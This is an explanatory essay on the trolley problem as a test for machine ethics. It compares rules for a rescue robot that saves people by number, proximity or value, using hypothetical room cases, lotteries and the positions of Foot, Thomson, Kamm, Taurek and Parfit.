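# The trolley problem as a test for machine ethics: choosing whom to save by number, proximity or value

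## The trolley problem and the three rules for choosing whom to save

The trolley problem is a family of invented cases in moral philosophy in which someone must decide who lives and who dies. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five people, and a person at a switch can send it down another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers have spent more than fifty years changing the details and comparing the resulting judgments. People who work on machine ethics use the problem to test rules that a machine could follow if it had to choose between lives. Three such rules are to save the most people, to save the nearest, and to save those whose lives someone has judged most valuable. Each sounds reasonable on its own, but it is easy to construct cases in which they conflict.

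### From Foot's tram to Thomson's series

The trolley problem comes from a 1967 paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the English philosopher Philippa Foot. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Foot examined it by comparing two cases. In one, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. The culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Either act would kill one person and save five. Foot thought it clear that the driver should steer towards the one man and that most people would be appalled if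 the judge framed the innocent man, and she wanted to know why the cases differed.

Philippa Foot's tram example takes up only a few lines of her 1967 paper, and similar cases are older. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp included one in a questionnaire on morals for undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. The single person in danger was the switchman's own child, so even this early version set closeness against number.

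Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the problem in a 1976 paper and expanded Foot's comparison into a series of cases. Lillehammer traces the changes in the Cambridge volume *The Trolley Problem*. A surgeon who could cut up one healthy person to save five patients replaced the judge as the standard contrast. Thomson then changed the driver to a passenger and, in 1985, to a bystander with no connection to the trolley. The 1976 paper also included a case with a man on a footbridge.

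Two versions of the trolley problem have become the standard pair. In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five track workers who cannot get out of its way. A bystander can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man. The only way to stop the trolley and save the five is to push the man off the bridge into its path, which will kill him.

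In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) held that the bystander may turn the trolley, and reported that everyone she had asked about the footbridge case thought the push impermissible. She later changed her mind about turning the trolley, but in a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 68 per cent of professional philosophers favoured turning it and 8 per cent opposed it. Lillehammer points out that in the academic literature the trolley problem is the comparison between two such cases, not any single story. The harms are the same in both, yet most people judge them differently. The puzzle is to explain why, for instance by whether the one person dies as a side effect or as a means.

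### Changing one feature at a time

The method behind the series resembles a controlled experiment. A philosopher takes two cases that are as alike as possible, changes one feature, and checks whether the verdict changes. If it does, that feature may be what makes the moral difference. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, lists what stays constant across the trolley cases. A process that nobody intends, such as a runaway train or an avalanche, is about to kill a larger number of people, usually five. An agent who is not to blame for the threat can step in, but doing so will somehow cause the death of a smaller number, usually one. Everyone at risk has the same moral standing, whatever their character and however much each stands to gain. Only how the one person would die varies. The cases probably use a trolley because rails suggest a process whose course is certain, so nobody has to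 think about probabilities.

In her Tanner Lectures, Frances Kamm also stipulates that the one person is equal in all morally relevant respects to each of the five. The classic cases thus keep the numbers at five and one and treat all the lives as equal. They can show whether numbers settle the question regardless of the means of rescue, but not whether a child should come before a pensioner or a neighbour before a stranger. Testing those rules for machines requires new cases in which age or distance varies.

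A common complaint is that nobody faces choices like these. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, answer that an invented case is usually a counterexample to one particular belief, so it need not resemble ordinary decisions. They compare it to a randomised trial of a cancer drug. Doctors rightly use the trial's findings, even though its conditions differ from those in a clinic, where doctor and patient choose a treatment together. The comparison seems fair, but it defends only the use of invented cases as counterexamples, and some uses of the trolley problem in engineering go further. Stoner and Swartwood also warn against treating an invented case as a model of a real choice, as a politician does when defending real torture with a story about a ticking bomb. An invented case can show that a rule gives an answer hardly anyone can accept, but a rule that passes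 every such test may still fail when a corridor is blocked or a sensor is faulty.

A single pair of cases may also be too little to show that a feature never matters. James Rachels compared two cases to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, two men each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does it, while the other finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems morally worse, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die could not matter in euthanasia either. *The Significance of Value Additivity* discusses Shelly Kagan's objection that this argument assumes moral value is additive, meaning that a feature contributes the same weight wherever it appears. If that assumption is false, a pair of cases can show that a feature matters in some situations but not that it never matters. So if distance makes no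 difference in one test, it could still matter in other rescues.

People's verdicts on trolley cases are not perfectly steady either. Kauppinen, who defends the method, cites experiments in which people's answers shifted with the order of the cases, their mood, and racially charged names for the characters. This is a reason to rely on patterns that persist when the cases are reworded, and to be wary of a rule supported only by one vivid story.

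### When the chooser is a machine

Machine ethics is the field concerned with making machines behave acceptably towards people. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says it treats machines as subjects whose own conduct is in question, whereas the larger part of AI ethics treats them as objects that people make and use. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. A lift door that reopens when it touches an arm is an implicit ethical agent, because its designer built in the safe behaviour and the door contains no principle. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from a principle that it represents. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) reserves autonomous moral decisions for explicit agents, but denies that they are full moral agents, since that would require a sense of self and accountability for what they do.

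Choosing which principle to install is difficult. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) starts from the fact that no ethical theory is widely accepted, so designers have no settled theory to implement.

The most famous proposal is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a short story published in 1942. It says that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The law works well enough when some course of action leaves everybody unharmed, but otherwise it gives no answer. A robot at the trolley switch breaks the law whatever it does, because turning the trolley injures one person and leaving it alone lets five come to harm. A rescue robot that can reach only one of several groups also breaks the law, even though it injures nobody, because it lets the other groups come to harm. Roboticists have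 since put a real machine in roughly this position.

One might repair the First Law by reading it as an instruction to cause or allow as little harm as possible. Someone then has to decide how to add up harm across people, whether two deaths are twice as bad as one, and whether it matters whose deaths they are. Asimov's wording includes no answers to these disputed questions, so anyone who repairs the law this way has to supply them and ends up writing a different rule.

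A bystander decides once, in seconds, about the people in view, whereas whoever writes a rule for a machine decides long in advance, without knowing who those people will be. The machine then applies that decision each time a similar situation arises.

Trolley cases mostly establish what a person may do, rather than what they must do. In a 1978 lecture replayed in Philosophy Talk's *Judith Jarvis Thomson*, Thomson mentioned that some of her students thought you must turn the trolley. She did not know whether you must, but it seemed to her that you certainly can. A bystander who may either turn the trolley or leave it alone can simply do either. A program has to return an action, so its programmer has to specify how it chooses, even if she has no view on which permissible action is better and only instructs it to draw lots.

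Intervening also carries what Thomson called a moral risk. The five on the main track might be Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the sixth man to the side track in the hope that someone will turn the trolley onto him. A bystander might notice this, but a program has only the inputs its designers gave it. If the input is a headcount, the program will always treat gangsters and workmen alike.

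A single trolley case doesn't show what happens when the same choice is repeated. A bystander who favours the young makes one choice, which is perhaps forgivable. If ten thousand robots have the same preference, old people as a group will come second whenever someone younger is also in danger, and they can know this in advance. But people can read a written rule, argue about it and correct it before anybody is at risk, which they can't do with a bystander's reflex.

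### Three rules as procedures

A decision rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that takes a description of a situation and returns one action. Stating one fully means specifying its input, the comparison it makes and its output.

Under the number rule, the machine counts the people who will die as a result of each available action and chooses the action with the fewest deaths. When outcomes are uncertain, it uses expected deaths instead, adding up each person's probability of dying under each action. The rule requires no information about who the people are.

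Under the proximity rule, the rescuer saves whoever is nearest. "Nearest" can refer to physical distance, the time the rescuer would take to reach the person, or relationship, as with a parent and child or a household robot and its owner. These measures can identify different people as nearest. For example, someone two metres away behind a locked door may take longer to reach than someone twenty metres down an open corridor. A designer therefore has to choose a measure before a machine can apply the rule.

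The value rule scores each person on some feature, such as youth, years left to live, social role or innocence, and chooses the action that saves those who score highest. When people come in groups, the rule also needs a way to combine individual scores into a group score. An average and a sum can give different answers. With a sum, enough low scorers will outweigh a few high scorers, so the choice depends partly on how many people are in each group, as it does under the number rule.

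All three rules also need a tie-breaker. If two groups of three people are in danger and the machine can save only one group, the number rule alone does not determine which group to save.

### The three-room case

In a hypothetical case, people are trapped in three rooms of a building. A rescue robot has time to save everyone in any one room, and everyone in the other two will die. The robot knows how far away each room is, how many people are in it and how old they are. The people do not differ in any other way that might matter.

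| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the robot | 5 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| People inside | one woman aged 40 | three people aged 75 | two children aged 10 |
| Deaths if the robot goes there | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Rule that selects the room | proximity | number | value, measured by youth |

If the robot follows the proximity rule, with distance measured in metres, it goes to the woman in Room A, and five people die. If it follows the number rule, it goes to Room B, and three people die, the fewest possible. If it follows the value rule and value means youth, it goes to the children in Room C.

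The robot is certain to reach whichever room it picks, so nearness does not improve anyone's chance of rescue. In a real building it usually would, and part of the appeal of going to the nearest room would then be that doing so saves more people. The stipulation separates that reason from any preference for nearness itself.

The robot does not kill anybody in this case, unlike in the switch and footbridge cases. Foot gave a closer example, in which a doctor can give the whole supply of a scarce drug to one patient or a fifth of it to each of five others. She thought we would feel bound to let the one die. Cases like these concern only whom to save, while the switch and footbridge cases mainly concern how a death comes about.

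The trolley method also works on the rooms, with each change made to the original setup. If Room B is moved to 4 m from the robot, the proximity rule switches to B, which the number rule already selects, while the value rule still selects C. If two more ten-year-olds are added to Room C, the number rule switches to C, which the value rule already selects. If the three people in Room B are five years old instead of 75, the value rule switches to B, and the other two rules select the same rooms as before because neither uses age.

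## Saving the greatest number

The number rule is easiest to defend in pure rescue, where the rescuer kills nobody and only decides whom to reach. If pᵢ(a) is the probability that person i dies when the machine takes action a, the machine picks the action that minimises the expected deaths

D(a) = p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + pₙ(a).

When every outcome is certain, each probability is 0 or 1 and D is just the number of deaths.

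### The three rooms when rescue can fail

In the original three-room case, rescue always succeeds and the robot goes to Room B under the number rule. In this version, smoke is spreading and the robot may fail to get anyone out of the room it chooses. Everyone in the other two rooms still dies. The chances of success in the table are invented.

| | Room A (one person) | Room B (three people) | Room C (two people) |
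|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if rescue is certain | 5 | **3** | 4 |
| Chance of success with smoke near B | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Expected deaths | 5.05 | 4.5 | **4.4** |
| Chance of success with smoke near B and C | 95% | 30% | 40% |
| Expected deaths | **5.05** | 5.1 | 5.2 |

When there is smoke near Room B, the robot goes to the children in Room C. When there is smoke near both B and C, it goes to the woman alone in Room A, so a robot following the number rule can end up going to the room with the fewest people. The margin in the second case is tiny, because if the true chance in Room B were 32 per cent instead of 30, the robot should have gone to Room B.

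If the goal is to minimise expected deaths, saving one person for certain is also exactly as good as an even chance of saving two. A designer who would accept more expected deaths in return for certainty needs a different rule.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's room

The obvious case for the number rule is that each death is a terrible loss, so fewer deaths are better. A less obvious argument is that people would choose the rule for themselves if they did not know which position they would occupy. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people in the building has a one in six chance of survival if the robot goes to Room A, one in two if it goes to Room B and one in three if it goes to Room C. All six would therefore want the robot to go to Room B, even if they were purely selfish. This argument does not require anyone to compare one person's death with several.

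The economist John Harsanyi gave the general form of this argument in 1953. If a person has an equal chance of occupying each of N positions, her expected utility is the sum of all the utilities divided by N, which is the average. By pursuing her own interest, she therefore chooses whatever gives the highest average utility. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in 2017. They argued that if owners could choose their own cars' crash settings, each would do better by protecting the occupants, whatever other owners did. But if every owner did this, all would be worse off than if every car minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller therefore favoured one compulsory setting. They concluded that self-interested people would agree on minimising harm, since nobody knows what position they will have in a future accident.

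Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, object that this argument would justify far too much. They compare it to John Harris's survival lottery, in which a computer randomly picks a healthy person for doctors to kill whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. The lottery improves everyone's chance of survival, so people who did not know their position should welcome it, yet hardly anyone thinks it acceptable. Similarly, a car that only minimised harm might drive into a roadside café to save more people on the road. Gogoll and Müller suggest that "all people affected" might need narrowing, but Hübner and White reply that the original argument gives no reason to leave bystanders out, since anyone could turn out to be one.

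Hübner and White would still minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but would give extra protection to the uninvolved. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" without choosing between them: anyone the crash would not touch if the car took no action, or anyone who can fairly expect to be safe where they are and has not accepted the risks of traffic. A motorist in the next lane is uninvolved under the first definition but involved under the second, so a programmer would have to choose one.

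Their objection doesn't undermine the number rule in the three rooms, where all six people are already in danger and the robot endangers nobody. But it shows that not knowing one's position can't fully justify the rule, because the same ignorance would also support the survival lottery.

### Taurek's coin toss

Some philosophers reject the number rule even in pure rescue. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) discussed Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either one patient, whom he called David, or five others. Taurek argued that if David owns the drug, he may take it himself without wronging anyone. Taurek concluded that any other owner could also side with David and give him the drug, so there is no general duty to save the five.

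Taurek also considered a case in which the drug's owner simply likes David. Many people would let the owner save David instead of the five others. Taurek thought that if five deaths were so much worse than one that the owner had a duty to save the five, merely liking David could hardly cancel that duty.

Both arguments rest on a view about what makes a death bad. When someone tells David that five deaths would be worse than his, Taurek has him ask for whom they would be worse. Each of the five would lose his life, just as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, Taurek would rescue five rather than one because he would add up what they were worth to him, but he did not think of people this way. If all six patients were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty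 people against one. Compared with saving the larger group, the coin toss raises expected deaths from 1 to 3 in the drug case and from 1 to 25.5 with fifty against one.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that David may save himself because the life is his own, and that other people do not share this permission. Most people think that a man need not give up his own arm to save a stranger's life. If that permission extended to everyone, as Taurek's view implies, a third party who could save either the arm or the life, and would lose nothing herself, would be free to save the arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepted this conclusion. Parfit thought it much easier to believe that people may give some priority to themselves, and this seems right.

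Parfit also disputed that equal concern requires a coin toss. "Each counts for one," he wrote. "That is why more count for more." He granted that there is some reason to give David a chance, but thought the four extra lives outweighed it.

Even Taurek allowed that some rescuers must save the larger group. He imagined a volcanic island with many people at the north end, a few at the south and a single Coast Guard ship between them. The ship belongs to the islanders. If they agreed to save as many people as possible before anyone knew where they would be, the captain has a duty to sail north. A fire service's robot is more like that ship than like a private supply of medicine, so Taurek's arguments have less force against a public machine than against a private rescuer.

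But Taurek added a condition that matters a good deal for machines. If most islanders live in the north, the southerners know beforehand that the policy will work against them, and an equal contribution to the ship buys them less protection. Someone who works alone every night at one end of a building is in the same position. Taurek thought the southerners could reasonably hold out for a fairer policy, a smaller contribution or some other compensation. Parfit answered that the larger group should pay the smaller group's share. This makes the contributions fair, but the night worker still has a worse chance of being rescued.

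### Saving the many without adding them up

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show that one should save the larger group without adding claims together. Scanlon in particular needed such an argument because his theory lets people object to a moral principle only as individuals. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, illustrates their reasoning with three patients. Alan needs all of a medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were ill, the reasons for saving them would balance and the rescuer could save either. Christine's need is a further reason on Bob's side, so it breaks the tie. If the rescuer tossed a coin anyway, Christine could complain that her presence had made no difference to the choice.

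Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that Christine's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Bob's, since if Bob were absent it would merely balance Alan's. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, agrees that the argument combines claims in such a case. Doggett objects instead that Christine's presence makes a difference even if the rescuer may save either side, because anyone who saves Bob must now save her too.

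Iwao Hirose gave another argument for saving the greater number. Saving Alan is as good as saving Bob alone. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, since it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan. Brooks answers that nobody in the case can save Bob alone, which seems a weak reply, because one can compare outcomes that nobody can bring about. A follower of Taurek would do better to deny that saving Alan and saving Bob are exactly equally good. If neither is better but they are not exactly equal either, saving Bob and Christine need not be better than saving Alan.

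Otsuka is probably right that the tie-breaking argument adds up claims. This is a serious problem for Scanlon, who wants to avoid adding them up, but a designer without that commitment can accept it.

*Save the Five* makes an argument that comes closer to persuading someone who rejects adding up losses across people. Six people are about to go to two islands, five to the larger and one to the smaller, and a die has already determined who will be alone. Nobody knows the result, and a rescuer must decide now where to send the only ship. Alex, one of the six, has a five in six chance of survival if the ship goes to the larger island and a one in six chance if it goes to the smaller. If he were the only person in danger, the rescuer should obviously give him the better chance. The same is true of each of the others, so the rescuer can decide to send the ship to the five without weighing one person's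 loss against another's.

A follower of Taurek could answer that the case changes once the rescuer knows who is on which island. The paper asks how much the rescuer would have to know. Learning that the person on the smaller island comes second in alphabetical order could hardly cancel a duty to save the five, and learning a name or seeing a photograph seems little more likely to do so. Perhaps a rescuer who knew all six people's lives in detail would be in a different position. A robot that detects one warm body in Room A and three in Room B has less information about them than their names would provide.

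### Weighted lotteries

A weighted lottery is a compromise between Taurek's coin and the number rule. In Jens Timmermann's version, each person at risk gets one ticket, and the rescuer saves the person whose ticket is drawn, along with anyone else who can be saved at the same time. With one person against five, the one has a 1/6 chance of being saved and the five have a 5/6 chance. On average, about 1.67 people die (5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5).

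| Procedure, one against five | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One ticket each | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

In the original three-room case, the lottery sends the robot to Room A with probability 1/6, Room B with probability 1/2 and Room C with probability 1/3. Expected deaths are about 3.67, compared with 3 under the number rule and 4 if the robot picks each room with equal probability.

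The lottery takes account of every person, since each additional person improves their group's odds, and it gives everyone some chance of being saved. Scanlon objects, in a remark Doggett quotes, that once each person's presence has counted as a reason for saving them, there is no need "to reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, argues that the lottery survives this criticism, while Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, thinks using one would be a mistake. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we have to choose between caring about numbers and caring about equal chances.

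The lottery's extra deaths add up when a machine uses it repeatedly. Over ten thousand emergencies with one person against five, about 10,000 people die under the number rule, 16,700 under the lottery and 30,000 under the coin toss. People who did not know whether they would be the one or among the five would not choose the lottery either, because it would give them about a 72 per cent chance of survival, against 83 per cent under the number rule. Someone can still favour the lottery because they think it is fairer, but they should be willing to defend the 6,700 extra deaths.

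### Small harms to many people

In the cases so far, everyone faces the same harm. The number rule counts only deaths, so to extend it to injuries and delays, a designer has to put different harms on one scale and add them up. Philosophers call this aggregation, and it can lead to conclusions that many people find hard to accept.

Scanlon's best-known example is the transmitter room, from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment in a television station has fallen on a technician called Jones, who is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, but waiting for the match to end would leave him in pain for an hour. If each viewer's annoyance has some small weight, the total annoyance of a large enough audience will outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones at once however many people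 are watching.

*Pulling the Lever in a Subway Problem* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Eleven years earlier, Jeff Kaufman was on a Boston subway train that began to leave a station while a man shouted that his arm was trapped in the door. Kaufman believed the man would lose his hand at the end of the platform, and pulled the emergency brake. He estimates that this could have delayed about 25,000 people by an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that adds up to about 4.3 years of waking life. Adding up the harms therefore means weighing the man's arm against 4.3 years of other people's time on stationary trains. Someone who refuses to add them compares the arm with one person's hour of delay, and would pull the brake even if it delayed 25 million people.

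Kaufman now thinks the door had probably caught only the man's bag. The comparison was therefore between a chance of losing an arm and a near-certain delay. Someone who refuses to add up delays still has to decide how large that chance must be to justify the delay. The threshold can't be zero, because trains could then never leave a station without some unacceptable risk.

Kaufman later realised that a serious injury would also have stopped the train, perhaps for longer. Pulling the brake therefore added to the delay only if he was wrong about the arm. If he had thought he had an even chance of being right, the expected extra delay would have been at most about 2.1 waking years, half the original figure. A machine that weighed one arm against 4.3 years would overstate the expected delay, even if it is right to add up the passengers' lost time.

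Taurek rejected aggregation here too, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Parfit replied that the claim is only that the headaches could together be as bad as a migraine, not that they add up to one. A person can sensibly judge that fifty headaches of her own would be worse than one migraine, and Parfit saw no reason why the idea of more suffering should stop making sense when fifty people have one headache each. He allowed that one might still help the person with the migraine first, either because that person would be worst off or because the urgency of a claim does not depend only on how bad the outcome is.

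Refusing to add harms at all can lead to circular preferences, as Otsuka illustrates in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three patients, and further pills would do them no good. The fourth patient would regain one limb for each pill. Suppose the doctor plans to give all three to the fourth patient. If she moves one pill to another patient, the fourth patient loses one limb and the other patient gains two, so the change looks like an improvement. The same is true of moving the second and third pills to the remaining two patients. After all three moves, the fourth patient has lost three limbs compared with the original plan, and nobody else has gained more than two. If the doctor compares only one person with another, she must prefer the original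 plan to this outcome, even though she preferred each change that led to it.

Many philosophers therefore accept limited aggregation, in which smaller harms can add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) contrasts two cases. When the choice is between saving a life and preventing headaches, the number of headaches doesn't seem to matter at all, but when it is between saving one person's legs and other people's arms, the claims are much closer in strength. Limited aggregation fits most people's reactions to the transmitter room while still allowing numbers to count between similar harms.

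If smaller harms count against a larger one only when they are close enough to it in severity, somebody has to decide where "close enough" ends, and harms on either side of that line will get very different treatment. Choices among three or more options can also leave every option beaten by another. Suppose a robot can save one person's life, a thousand people's legs or a million people's fingertips. Legs are close enough to a life to count against it, and fingertips are close enough to legs but not to a life. The thousand legs may then outweigh the life, and the million fingertips may outweigh the legs, but the life outweighs any number of fingertips. Henning (2023) defends an account of why numbers matter that is meant to remove this apparent paradox. Until designers settle on some such account, a robot that compares options two at a time may choose differently depending on the order in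 which it compares them.

### When the numbers are equal

If one of the three people in Room B had already left the building, Rooms B and C would each contain two people and the number rule would need its tie-breaker. Parfit thought that tossing a coin to choose between two strangers' lives has no drawback and has the benefit of giving both a chance. Many writers go further and say the rescuer must use a lottery. *From Choice to Chance?* questions whether there is such a duty, and Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, thinks the usual arguments justify lotteries in fewer cases than their supporters suppose.

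A programmer must decide what the robot does when two rooms hold the same number of people. If it always chooses the room that comes first on its list, the people in Room C will lose every tie with Room B. Drawing lots avoids this by giving the tied rooms an equal chance.

Exact ties will be rare once the robot works with estimated probabilities. If it estimates the chance of success at 80.1 per cent in Room B and 80.0 per cent in Room C, the expected difference is two thousandths of a death. That difference is probably sensor noise, but under the number rule as written the robot must go to Room B. The programmer can set a margin within which two rooms count as tied, and then choose how the robot breaks ties. She could have it draw lots, go to Room B because it is ten metres nearer, or go to Room C because the people there are children.

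## Why the same numbers get different verdicts

The rescue robot kills nobody, whichever room it picks. The number rule is harder to accept when saving a larger group requires killing someone who would otherwise have been safe. Most people approve of killing one person to save five in some cases and condemn it in others.

### One death against five, four times

In Thomson's 1985 version of the surgeon case, five patients will die today without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man of the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon asks him to donate. The young man sympathises but refuses. The surgeon could cut him up anyway and save all five, but everyone Thomson asked said this would be wrong.

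In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track beyond the five workers. A trolley sent down it would come back and kill them from the other side, except that a heavy man is standing on the side track and his body would stop it. Thomson thought a bystander may turn the trolley here too. Some people felt more uneasy about this than about the switch case, but she could not believe that a bit of extra track made a major moral difference.

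| Case | How the one person dies | Deaths if the agent acts | Deaths if not | Usual verdict on acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on a side track | 1 | 5 | Permissible |
| Loop | The trolley hits him, and his body stops it | 1 | 5 | Permissible, with more doubt |
| Footbridge | The agent pushes him in front of the trolley | 1 | 5 | Wrong |
| Surgeon | The surgeon removes his organs | 1 | 5 | Wrong |

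The death counts are the same in all four cases, so a rule based only on them must give the same answer each time. A machine that follows the number rule turns the trolley and also cuts up the young man. Requiring more lives saved per death doesn't separate the cases. A machine that may kill one person only to save at least ten would kill in none of the four cases as they stand, but in all of them if there were ten workers and ten patients. To match the usual verdicts, a rule needs some further input, and philosophers disagree about what that input should be.

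### Killing and letting die

Foot argued that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The surgeon would have to kill one person to help five, so he must not operate. The driver of the runaway tram will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as possible.

Thomson's bystander case is a problem for this answer. The bystander kills one person if he throws the switch and lets five die if he doesn't. The surgeon faces the same choice, yet most people think the bystander may throw the switch.

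Foot's answer also seems to permit too much. Thomson imagined that the surgeon's five patients are dying because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed them, so he too must choose between killing five and killing one, yet he still may not cut up the young man. One could reply that only what the agent does now should count, and that the surgeon poisoned his patients in the past. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, gives a case that this reply does not cover. The driver is about to run over five people and can stop only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Either killing would take place now, but Kamm thinks the driver may not press the button, just as the surgeon may not operate.

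The difference between killing and letting die may still matter in another way. Kamm suggests it could explain why a driver has a duty to turn the trolley while a bystander is only permitted to.

### Double effect and the trouble with loops

The doctrine of double effect matches the usual verdict in three of the four cases. The worker's death in the switch case is a side effect of moving the trolley, whereas the surgeon and the person who pushes someone off the footbridge use their victims as a means of saving the others.

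Applying the doctrine requires telling a means from a side effect. Thomson considered a test that asks whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. In the switch case he could, because he could still turn the trolley onto the empty side track. The surgeon could not, because he would have no organs to transplant, and neither could the agent on the footbridge, who would have no one to push in front of the trolley.

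In the loop case, the trolley would run round the side track and kill the five if the heavy man were not on it. The bystander needs the heavy man just as the surgeon needs the young man, so by this test the bystander uses him as a means. A defender of double effect can accept this and say that turning the trolley onto the loop is wrong. But then whether a bystander may throw the switch depends on how the rails run behind the five workers, which is hard to believe.

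Double effect also allows some killings that seem wrong. In another of Foot's cases, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. His death would not help save the others, so it would be only a side effect, and five lives outweigh one. Foot and Thomson both thought the hospital must not make the gas.

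Kamm doubts whether intentions matter here. Suppose the man on the side track is the driver's enemy, and the driver turns the trolley only because he wants the man dead. Kamm thinks the driver is still permitted to turn it. His motive makes him a worse person, but the five have just as much reason to want the trolley turned.

### Redirecting an existing threat

In 1985, Thomson argued that an agent may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe that person's rights. A bystander who diverts the trolley only reduces the number of people it kills, since it will kill someone whatever he does.

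This explains the loop case, where the trolley is again the existing threat, and the hospital case, where the fumes would be a new danger. Thomson tested the idea by changing where the fumes came from. She thought that if a heating system next door were already sending them towards a room of five, it would be permissible to deflect them towards a room of one.

On the footbridge, the agent also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five, so the verdict depends on the condition about rights. Pushing someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a side track would do the worker there no wrong if it missed him. Thomson also considered an agent who only wobbles the handrail the man is leaning on. Wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, but the plan works only if the man falls, so she counted making him fall as part of the means.

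The condition needs a further qualification. Suppose the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing the one worker's land, or can work it only with the worker's nail file. Most people think these small infringements do not matter, so Thomson suggested that only infringements of especially stringent rights count. That is plausible, but a designer would then need a ranked list of rights. Thomson also admitted that it was not clear to her why only redirecting a threat should be exempt.

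### Kamm's refinements

Kamm argues that the permission to redirect an existing threat is only one example of a more general permission. In one of her cases, the five are sitting on a large turntable, and a bystander can swing them out of the trolley's way. When they reach safety, their weight starts a rockslide that kills someone. The rockslide is a new threat, since the rocks endangered nobody beforehand, but Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table.

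Kamm contrasts this with a case in which a bystander can save the five by driving a second trolley into the first, but the second trolley will run someone over on its way. Doing so seems wrong. Under her Principle of Permissible Harm, harm is permissible if it results from the five being safe or from the removal of whatever threatened them, but not if it comes directly from a separate device, such as the second trolley or a bomb, that the agent uses to save them. Kamm suggests that in the permissible cases one person takes another's place as the victim, while in the impermissible ones the agent subordinates one person to others.

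Her principle allows the agent to turn the trolley in the loop case. Turning it frees the five from the only danger they originally faced. It also creates a new danger, since the trolley may come back around the loop, but the man's body stops it. Suppose instead that a tractor is also about to kill the five, and that the turned trolley will hit a man whose body will stop the tractor. The principle does not allow the turn in this case, because the agent needs the man's death to deal with a danger that would exist even if the trolley were not turned.

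Kamm found a counterexample to her own principle as she had worded it. If the turned trolley stops the tractor by rolling over a switch and kills a man only as a side effect, turning it seems fine, but the principle forbids it. She concluded that the principle needs amending and warns that work on the trolley problem tends to go this way, with each new principle prompting another case. Many people probably have no firm reaction to cases this complicated, which leaves a principle nothing to explain.

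### Thomson's change of mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. Her argument starts from a case in which the bystander has three options. He can send the trolley to the right, where it will kill one worker, send it to the left, where it will kill him instead, or do nothing and let the five die.

Thomson argued that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can bear the loss himself, may not impose it on another person. So a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto the worker instead. He has no duty to give up his own life either, so he may let the five die. In the ordinary switch case he cannot sacrifice himself, but Thomson thought he still could not decently impose on the worker a sacrifice that he would refuse to make. The worker has not agreed to die and need not agree. A driver's position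 is different because he will unjustly kill five people if he does not turn.

This would restore Foot's explanation. In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) says that Thomson despairs of solving the trolley problem but also denies that it needs a solution, because on her new view people were wrong about the switch.

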